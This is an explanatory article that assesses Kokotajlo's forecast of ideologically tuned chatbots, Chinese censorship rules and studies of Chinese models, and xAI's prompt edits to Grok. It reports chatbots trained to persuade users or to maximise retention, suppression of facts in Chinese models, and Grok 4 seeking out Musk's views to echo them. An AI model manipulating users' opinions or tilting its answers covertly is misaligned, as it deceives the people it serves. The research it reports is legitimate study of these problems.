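# Chatbots trained to hold political ideologies: Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and how it fared

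## What Kokotajlo predicted in 2021, and how he later judged it

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. People ask them about taxes, abortion and Taiwan as well as recipes, and how they answer has become a political matter. Chinese rules require them to uphold the state's values, Elon Musk's company xAI has tried to move its chatbot Grok away from the liberal mainstream, and the US government has pressured developers over what its officials call "woke AI".

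On 6 August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and forecasting. In it, he predicted that chatbots would be trained to hold political ideologies. Kokotajlo then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI hired him the following year. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

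Kokotajlo's 2021 post is a story told year by year. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. The story was the most plausible detailed course of events he could think of, but that doesn't mean he thought each event was likely. A story with dozens of details will be wrong somewhere even if each detail is a good guess, and he wrote at the time, "I fully expect the actual world to diverge quickly". Most of the post is about the size of models, the supply of chips and the arrival of AI assistants. It discusses politics in a few paragraphs under 2024 and at greater length under 2026.

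### Where a chatbot's opinions come from

A chatbot's "opinion" is shorthand for a regular pattern in its answers. That pattern can enter at several points, which differ a lot in cost and in how easily an outsider can spot them.

Pre-training data is the large collection of web pages, books and forum posts that a model first learns from. If that text leans one way on immigration, the model's answers will tend to lean the same way. A measurable lean of this kind is a political slant, whether or not anyone intended it.

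Fine-tuning is further training that shapes how the model answers, and it takes far less computation than pre-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or they let it produce answers and give each one a score, called the reward signal. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so the model drifts towards whatever the score measures.

After training, the operator still has two tools. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user writes anything, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes. An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer and blocks or replaces the ones it flags. The user then usually sees a refusal, but the model itself doesn't change. Ideological tuning is the deliberate use of fine-tuning, a system prompt or a filter to favour one political outlook.

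Kokotajlo's story is mainly about fine-tuning, and how the chatbot behaves depends heavily on what the reward signal measures. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to favour a carbon tax. A rater can read each answer and score it by whether it supports the tax, which trains the chatbot to recite that position. Or the company can ask users to rate their support for the tax from one to seven before and after the conversation, and use the difference as the score. This trains the chatbot to do whatever raises users' support, which might include never stating the position at all.

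### The story, 2024 to 2026

Kokotajlo writes that chatbots of the 2010s would detect a controversial topic and then change the subject or give a canned reply, which bored even the people who agreed with it. By 2024 in his story, companies train chatbots to respond more naturally and reward them partly for "whether they successfully convince the human to have better views". The companies decide which views count as better, and they believe they are doing good.

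That year of the story also includes means of persuasion other than chatbots. Publishers and campaigns tune articles with a reward signal drawn from opinion polls, first in 2022 to reduce vaccine hesitancy and then heavily before the 2024 presidential election. Social networks adjust their feeds to make users less likely to post something censorable within the next 48 hours. Governments in China and elsewhere pursue the same technology "with more gusto".

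By 2026 companies require their chatbots to "consistently parrot the party line about political and moral questions". Kokotajlo describes how this comes about, and it's a loop:

- A chatbot says something that offends a group of people.
- They share screenshots and start hashtags.
- The company, under pressure, "fiddles with the reward function and training data" until the chatbot says the right thing.
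- Repeat.

A chatbot's political line builds up from complaints, even if nobody involved has a political agenda, and its content depends on whose complaints the company fears. Some chief executives in the story do have an agenda and try to stop their chatbots from saying anything that might encourage higher taxes or heavier regulation, but many of their employees oppose them, and they succeed only some of the time.

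In the post's tenth footnote, Kokotajlo allows for a different outcome of the loop. He expects the chatbot to end up with evasive answers where two opposed groups are both powerful. The same loop could therefore produce a chatbot that takes the progressive side on abortion or one that dodges the question. Evidence that companies retrain their models after scandals doesn't by itself show that the models acquire a party line, which can only be established by looking at their answers.

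In Kokotajlo's forecast, the leading chatbots take a left-wing line. They complain that "the status quo is unjust" and wish for humans and AIs to live together in automated luxury. Chatbots from the Western Right, China and Russia take different political and moral positions and are "generally less advanced". He explains this economically: large models are expensive and need rare expertise, so small businesses find it easier to rent Google's models, and accept the censorship and propaganda that come with them, than to build their own.

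In his example of a group that builds its own anyway, the Mormons create the "Christian Coalition" stack, a full set of internet services with an email client, a social network, a payment processor and a news aggregator. Users can argue for the literal truth of the Bible, and young people who talk about sex get content that nudges them towards abstinence. The stack is buggy and lacks features. Its propaganda uses smaller, older models and is "years behind the state of the art".

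In Kokotajlo's forecast, many small filter bubbles then merge into four very large ones, which he calls territories. Each is a part of the internet with its own regime of censorship and propaganda, under the Western Left, the Western Right, the Chinese Communist Party or Vladimir Putin. "Most people mostly confine their internet activity to one territory", he writes, and they conform to the opinions promoted there without noticing. People who remember 2021 think of it as a golden age of tolerance. Western governments can barely function, because their politicians come out of the same environment, and people call it a miracle that the United States has avoided civil war. Various countries have "patchwork" rules against AI propaganda, which are often poorly enforced. A rule might cover Facebook but not the *New York Times*, or advertisers but not political campaigns.

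### The argument behind the story

Kokotajlo had worked out most of the reasoning nine months earlier in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay he labelled as speculation. It lists six kinds of tool that might make people easier to persuade, including chatbots, software that analyses audiences, and drugs that make people suggestible. He imagined companies optimising chatbots for engagement, with millions of daily users, and then retraining them to persuade those users "that certain governments are good, that certain ideologies are true". He added: "Perhaps no one would do this, but I'm not optimistic."

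Kokotajlo expected such tools to improve for two reasons. First, language models had made it easy to estimate a person's ideology from text, and developers can use a quantity they can measure as a training target. Second, a human persuader learns from a few hundred conversations, while a system with access to millions could find tactics that no person would. To illustrate the sort of slow, indirect effect he had in mind, he gave an example with invented figures, in which the right sequence of challenges and changes of subject leaves half of some demographic group open to an argument a week later, compared with a tenth without it.

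Kokotajlo based the territories on a further argument, that ideologies with more followers have more money and data, so they can build better persuasion tools and win still more followers. He concluded that the likely result was "a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies". A reader objected that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave. Kokotajlo agreed and said he was perhaps wrong to stress the number. This weakens the case for four great territories in particular, since the public could just as easily split into many camps that are hard to leave as into a few.

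The essay is also milder than the story that grew out of it. In 2020 Kokotajlo expected progress in persuasion to be gradual and defences to improve as well. He expected the net effect to be "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning society would get somewhat worse at working out what is true. About a year later, he was still unsure whether chatbots would ever matter much for persuasion, and thought other tools might always work better.

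### Later verdicts

He began to back away from parts of the story within weeks. In August 2021, a reader commented that splitting the internet into territories seemed likely to take more than five years. Kokotajlo replied that a separate world of right-wing media and social networks was already forming, but he granted that it was "probably too bold" to predict a complete right-wing stack by 2024 or so, and that most of the Western Right would probably still be on Facebook. He thought five years was enough for something like the Christian Coalition stack to get started.

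Soon after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "a bit less concerned" about AI propaganda than he had been. He gave no real reason and allowed that he might just be in a better mood. In October 2023 he revised his view more substantially. Users did want uncensored chatbots, as he had expected, but he thought the handful of large companies that controlled the best models faced too little competition to have to offer them. Smaller models would serve dissatisfied users, and "most people will most of the time use the best models". He was writing chiefly about whether chatbots would be free to discuss their own feelings and rights, but the argument also weakens his forecast of separate territories, because the public can't easily divide up by chatbot if nearly everyone uses the same few products.

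The first systematic check came in February 2025, when a LessWrong user posted *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The grader took every meaningful prediction for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and scored each for correctness and difficulty. Of 35 predictions, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right and 7 were wrong. (The post's total row gives the last two figures as 8 and 6 because of an addition error.) Accuracy fell from 7 of 9 predictions for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader's impression was that specific technical claims did better than claims about society.

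That's an impressive record for a story written before ChatGPT, but it's little evidence about political chatbots. The grader spent roughly an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and stopped before 2026, the year in which Kokotajlo puts the party line, the rival chatbots and the territories. The grader's list also didn't include one of the persuasion forecasts, the use of AI against vaccine hesitancy, but an OpenAI model that the grader was testing on the same text identified it.

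Kokotajlo answered in the comments that the part about the Mormons "totally didn't happen". He half-jokingly suggested that things might be on track because Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created the social network Truth Social, but noted that plenty of leftists were still on Twitter. Two months later, in *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, praised the 2021 post in the strongest terms and listed only a few errors. One was the predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda, which "failed to materialize".

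By 2026 Kokotajlo largely agreed. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, took him through the post year by year for the magazine *Asterisk*, and he said of propaganda that he had "basically missed this". Some of it had happened, but less than he had feared. His main explanation is that the politics of technology companies changed. In 2021 many of them seemed to him to be openly on the left and to be using moderation to steer public debate. He assumed that they would keep doing so with better tools, and that the right would leave and build its own services. Instead, steering debate "became uncool", some companies went over to Trump, and others became more neutral, so the right had less reason to leave. The right also got X, as Musk renamed Twitter, without having to build a rival from nothing, and X never became a complete echo chamber. He told Collier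 that he would have counted the forecast as a success if users had split more thoroughly between X and its competitor Bluesky.

He also gave a technical explanation, which applies to chatbots that learn to persuade. To train one, a company must measure whether a user's opinion has changed and use that as the reward signal, which is hard, especially on the timescale that training needs. It is much easier to measure whether a user keeps coming back. Kokotajlo said that someone at OpenAI had told him the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT for retention and paid upgrades. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with his explanation. The method he described in 2021 exists, and companies have an easier and more profitable target for it than political opinion.

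He did not give up the forecast entirely. He has "huge error bars" on the effect of AI propaganda, which might be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. He also told Collier that openly partisan chatbots were never his main worry, because anyone serious about shifting votes would give a chatbot "a very slight tilt" that outsiders wouldn't notice. That only partly matches his forecast, which described subtle nudging in 2024 but an open party line in 2026, along with rival chatbots whose different politics were also open. A tilt too slight to notice would also be hard to disprove. Kokotajlo suggests studying the effect on users instead of the wording of the answers. He doubts that companies are tilting their chatbots this way, since no whistleblower has come forward and the companies seem keen to stay on good terms with both parties.

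### Five questions

"Propaganda", in these verdicts, covers bot farms, newsfeeds, censorship, partisan chatbots and the splitting of the internet all at once. A chatbot can hold a political line without changing anyone's mind, and it can change minds without the public sorting itself by chatbot, so a miss on one count leaves the others open. Taken apart, the forecast puts five questions to the evidence:

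1. Do companies train chatbots to give approved answers on political questions, and is public offence what drives the retraining? Evasion and refusal count as a different result from a party line.
2. Do chatbots from the Western Right, China and Russia give different political answers from the leading American ones, and are they less capable?
3. Does anyone reward a chatbot for changing its users' opinions? A slanted answer doesn't settle this. It takes evidence about the reward signal, or about the users.
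4. Do most people keep to the chatbots and online services of one political side?
5. Has polarisation worsened because of AI, and are the rules against AI propaganda as patchy as Kokotajlo expected?

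## Values required by the state: China's chatbots

Kokotajlo forecast that chatbots would hold a party line, and in China the law requires it. A state-mandated value is a political or moral position that the law requires a provider to uphold in its chatbot's answers. For example, a chatbot expresses a state-mandated value if, when asked whether Taiwan is a country, it replies that Taiwan has always been part of China because a regulator checks for that answer. If it replies that it can't discuss the subject, that is a refusal, which gives the user neither doctrine nor information. A chatbot may also lean towards Beijing even if its developers never considered Taiwan, because censors had already shaped the Chinese text it learned from. Studies of real chatbots have found all three, sometimes in the same model.

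### From a law to a pass mark

The Chinese government regulates chatbots much as it regulates social media, by making companies do the censoring and punishing those that do it badly. Pan and Xu (2026) describe in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* how the government extended this system to AI in 2023 with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of values. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

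Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before the public can use it. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The regulator also intervenes after launch. It said that during a campaign in 2025, the companies Baichuan and 360 made changes: Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

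"Harming the nation's image" is too vague for an engineer to test. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, gives engineers numbers to test against. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are among the companies it governs, helped draft it.

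The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of core socialist values, including separatism, damage to the national image, and "false and harmful information". Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and, for specialised services like medical advice, plain inaccuracy. Providers then have to run several checks:

- **Training data.** The provider samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the source is out. The provider filters whatever remains, and must combine any foreign data with domestic data.
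- **Answers.** At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more for each political risk, and updates it monthly.
- **Refusals.** The provider keeps one bank of questions that the chatbot should refuse and another of questions that it should answer, each with at least 500 entries. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and at most 5% of a sample from the second.

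The sizes of the question banks and the marks for refusals come from an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text contains the 90% mark and a general rule that the chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and answer everything else. The appendix also specifies that the questions to be answered should cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.

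The rules probably affect how a chatbot answers "Is China an autocracy?" at several stages, though each company writes its own question banks, so how a given company would class the question is a guess. Web pages that call China an autocracy may count as harming the national image. If more than 5% of the pages on a foreign news site have problems of this kind, the site is excluded from the training data, and filters remove such pages from other sites. During fine-tuning, staff label example answers for safety and a reviewer approves each label. In testing, a plain "yes" fails. A refusal probably fails too, because the question is about China's political system and isn't obviously extreme, and the chatbot can refuse only 15 of the 300 questions in a sample of this kind. To pass, it has to argue that China is a democracy. If the user asks for a pamphlet against one-party rule instead, the chatbot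 should refuse. After launch, the provider must scan what users type, and it can suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden content.

The rule against refusing too much therefore pushes companies away from evasion and towards a party line. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected evasive answers where two opposed groups were both powerful, but a Chinese provider has to satisfy only one. His loop of screenshots and hashtags also matters less here because, although the standard requires a channel for public complaints, the regulator can object before the public has seen the chatbot.

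It is uncertain how strictly anyone applies the standard. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its tougher measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry. Its 90% pass mark also allows one in ten sampled answers to fail.

### What the models answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, and ChatGLM 10%. No GPT or Llama model refused more than 3% of the time.

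When the Chinese models did answer, they were sometimes badly wrong. DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Another model's answer to a question about internet censorship was close to what the standard rewards. It stated that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and left out the Great Firewall.

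Pan and Xu then asked whether censored training data alone could explain the refusals. If it could, the models should refuse mainly in Chinese, because a model draws more on English text when the question is in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between countries also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the explanation that Chinese developers generally lacked skill or money. Of the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least, and it was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect.

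This points to deliberate constraints, though Pan and Xu note that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Their count also included replies such as "I do not know", some of which may have been honest. The language pattern doesn't hold for every model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. Moonshot may have tuned the model more heavily in Chinese, or the difference may come from the training data.

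The models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023 and early 2025. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in July 2026. It asked each model in English to write social media posts based on 50 harmless political facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-grounded claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table gives the share of responses in which the model wrote the post without watering down the claim.

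| Model | Developer | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70% | 83% |

Z.ai works under the same law as DeepSeek, but the willingness of its model, GLM 5.2, fell by only 7 points, less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Z.ai might apply filters inside China that foreign developers don't encounter, but this test can't establish that. A model's Chinese origin doesn't reliably predict how it will behave abroad.

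The political scientist Messing (2026) compared nine current models' answers to questions about China and ranked the models by how favourable their answers were. DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's current flagship, was the most favourable in both Chinese and English. Even in English it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy", so the model declines to help with criticism and also follows a party line when it does answer.

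### How deep the party line goes

Collier's *Asterisk* interview reported the view that Chinese chatbots are ordinary models with the party line crudely layered on top. Researchers can test this with open-weight models by running them without the company's servers and checking how much of the party line remains.

Filters outside the model do some of the censoring. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that check questions and answers in the official app for its model R1, and interrupt or overwrite replies about Tiananmen or Taiwan. Moonshot runs a similar filter, which blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China in the test by Quelle and colleagues.

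A downloaded copy of R1 runs without the app's filters, but the model still censors. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *R1dacted* (2025) documents that on sensitive questions about China, a downloaded copy often skips the reasoning and gives a refusal or a stock passage in praise of China. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), this behavior carries over to models distilled from R1, which developers train to imitate R1's answers.

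*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics with those of mostly Western models. R1's answers clearly diverged, but those from the copy of R1 that Amazon hosts did not, which doesn't fit the other findings. The audit measured average distance from other models' answers, so it may have missed censorship that appears only on some questions. Alternatively, Amazon's set-up may change the model's behaviour.

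Retraining removes much of the censorship. Lin describes independent groups that fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions or edited the weights most associated with censorship. The resulting models refused less and kept most of their reasoning ability. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models sometimes state the facts they usually suppress, and that retraining for honesty reduces their false answers but does not eliminate them.

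Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, searched for features (patterns of internal activity that researchers can turn up or down) that were present in one model and missing from another. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Communist Party, and adjusting it switched censorship and pro-government answers on or off. They found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In Meta's Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism, and turning it up produced claims of American superiority.

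The filters and stock replies can fairly be called "crude", but this "outer layer" is only part of the mechanism. The rest is in the model's weights, where developers can weaken it but have trouble removing it completely. The idea of an ordinary model underneath is also doubtful. Lin argues that pre-training gives every model the norms and omissions of its data, so there is no neutral core to recover.

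### Chinese state media in American models

That argument applies to American models too. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses six studies to trace text from Chinese state media into American chatbots that no Chinese regulator controls.

They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train models, for long overlaps with newspaper articles that the party had scripted and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread to other parts of the web.

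American companies keep their training data secret, so the team tested it indirectly. They gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. This suggests the phrases were in the training data.

The team then tested cause and effect by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model called China autocratic. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China democratic, which is also the answer that Chinese law favours. A version trained on the same number of ordinary Chinese web documents still called China autocratic.

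GPT-3.5's answers about China tended to be more favourable to the government when the question was in Chinese than when it was in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to the same question, one asked in each language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they did no better than chance. The researchers found a similar gap with questions from real users.

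Finally, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more a chatbot's answers in that country's language tended to favour its government, compared with answers in English. This finding is a correlation, and other differences between countries might contribute to it. The measure is also relative, so an answer can be more favourable to the government than its English counterpart and still be critical. They admit that they can't see how companies train their models and that no single study settles the matter, but the Llama experiment makes their explanation hard to dismiss.

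The effect persists in newer models. Messing, who worked on the *Nature* paper, repeated the main tests on current models and found the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries, with a correlation of −0.89. Every model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The new models also completed state-media phrases far more often than the old ones.

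China's route to chatbots with political values differs from the one Kokotajlo forecast, because it didn't require anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic to tune a chatbot.

Governments could try to exploit it. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and Quelle and colleagues cite suspicions that it was trying to contaminate AI training data and chatbots' answers. So far, American chatbots resist outright falsehoods fairly well. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked the six most popular chatbots in the United States 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. All six, for instance,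 rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

The test was in English, and the chatbots could search the web, where they may have found fact-checks. The results don't contradict Waight and colleagues, because a chatbot can reject a fake story about a monastery and still describe the Communist Party more warmly in Chinese than in English.

### Months behind, and in use abroad

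The Chinese part of the forecast was the easiest to get right. By 2021 Beijing had spent years making internet companies censor their users, and had added a cybersecurity law in 2017 and rules on online content in 2020. Anyone who expected China to have popular chatbots could expect it to censor them too. Kokotajlo deserves more credit for predicting that the chatbots would give approved answers, since it would have been simpler to guess that they would refuse to answer.

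His claim that Chinese chatbots would be "generally less advanced" also holds, but by a modest margin. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models at hacking tasks. The American and British government bodies that made these assessments have a stake in the comparison, but both assessments found the Chinese model behind.

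Kokotajlo's forecast was less informative about what Chinese companies would do with their models. In his story, small businesses rent from Google, but businesses can now download a Chinese model for free. Amazon hosts R1 for its customers, and GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists, runs on Alibaba's Qwen, which has led some geologists to worry about censorship. The Interim Measures don't apply to companies that don't serve the public in mainland China, so foreign developers with no public service there aren't legally required to follow the party line. They still get whatever part of it was trained into the model's weights, and may not notice.

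China's chatbots fit poorly with the idea of closed territories. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, so most people there use chatbots under one censorship regime, but the state imposed this, rather than users sorting themselves by ideology. Chinese models also go abroad, where outsiders can retrain them to drop much of the official line, and text from Chinese state media ends up in the American models that China blocks.

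## Values chosen by an owner: Grok and the smaller right-wing chatbots

Where no law fixes a chatbot's politics, tuning by an owner can: the person who controls the company orders changes so that the chatbot agrees with them. This happened in the summer of 2025, when Elon Musk disliked one of Grok's answers about political violence and xAI rewrote the system prompt to change it. The new prompt also led Grok to praise Hitler, which was a malfunction because nobody at xAI wanted it. That summer Grok also sided with liberals on abortion, a slant that nobody chose and that came from most of its training text taking the same side.

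xAI describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Musk thinks that a model trained on web text starts out biased. In a post from July 2025, which appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he complained of a mountain of left-wing nonsense online and a much smaller right-wing one, because "The right doesn't write very much!" On this view, pushing Grok to the right corrects an error. The same edit looks like propaganda to someone who thinks Grok was accurate to begin with, so the stated aim settles little, and the edits themselves are better evidence.

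### What xAI changed in 2025

In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had edited the system prompt without asking anyone.

In May Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the killing of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions. When a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it discussed the murder of farmers and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations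 freakout*. xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported.

The July episode began when a user on X objected to Grok's claim that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), provided they were well substantiated. xAI also instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased (Fortune, 2025). This closely resembles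 Kokotajlo's loop of offence and correction, but xAI was responding to its owner instead of to public pressure, and it edited a prompt without retraining the model.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused the account's replies that evening. In its apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a different change, a software update late on 7 July that accidentally restored a set of old instructions for 16 hours. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

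These accounts could all be true, but outsiders can't check them. One of the old instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Simon Willison, a programmer, pointed out that this sentence was missing from xAI's published prompt history. The openness promised in May therefore didn't extend to the instruction that xAI blamed in July. Even if the update was an accident, somebody had once written those instructions on purpose, so the episode is hard to call purely a malfunction.

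xAI deleted the old code. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, and by 15 July it had restored the permission to be politically incorrect.

Grok 4, which xAI released that month, also picked up Musk's opinions in another way. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said to match it. By xAI's account, the model inferred on its own whose opinions to look up. xAI acknowledged the behavior in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, and adjusted the prompt.

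To measure the effect of the prompt changes, the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under each of the prompts xAI had used. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the prompt of 6 July it named the left, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

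The reporters also tested a version sold to businesses without these prompts, and its answers were about as neutral as those of ChatGPT or Gemini. So in mid-2025, much of Grok's right-wing slant came from a page of instructions that xAI could quickly rewrite.

### Grok and its rivals in 2026

Later tests mostly put Grok to the right of other chatbots, though by differing amounts. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) took eight models through 20 role-play scenarios. In one, the model's city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model to sue, crime falls, and the system wrongly flags the model as a suspect. Three models, including Grok and Claude, which were also among the eight tested, rated how strongly each response expressed ten values, such as egalitarianism and individual responsibility. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from −100 (right)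 to +100 (left).

Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, and its seven rivals averaged between +25 and +39. Grok's score varied so much between scenarios that it wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. (The paper's breakdown by value gives different totals, −17.8 for Grok and +14 to +28 for the others, but the order is similar where it matters: Grok is the only model below zero.)

The judges gave a deliberately balanced answer +15.5, however, so zero isn't neutral on this scale. Measured from +15.5, Grok was about 23 points to the right and Llama, the most left-leaning model, was about 23 points to the left.

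Grok's conservatism combined the highest scores of any model on individual responsibility and moral certainty with a low score on deference to authority. In the camera scenario, it called the police slogan "nothing to hide, nothing to fear" authoritarian. It opposed a carbon tax and a $25 minimum wage. Like every other model, it would let speakers with extreme views give a talk.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) scored six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's 2026 election. Grok agreed least with the others. The scores below come from neutral prompts. Positive scores mean support, and a party fully in favour would score +2.

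| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Make immigrants qualify for welfare | +1.57 | +0.71 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Permit life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

The other models leaned the same way as Grok on immigration and crime, but less strongly. Grok took the opposite side from them on only one of these five propositions, the one on gender.

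The wording of a prompt can affect the results as much as the choice of model. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared Grok 4.3 with GPT-5.4 mini and found that both favoured urgent action on climate change, though Grok did so slightly less. Grok was also more willing to help write texts that played down the urgency. But when the researchers changed how they constructed their prompts, both models' results shifted, and this effect was more consistent than the models' leanings. Differences in prompts may partly explain why studies conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that places Grok with the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

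xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that the company presents as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats this was true only about half the time, because Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left. The pattern followed each politician's ideology more than their party.

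### Is a right-wing chatbot hard to build?

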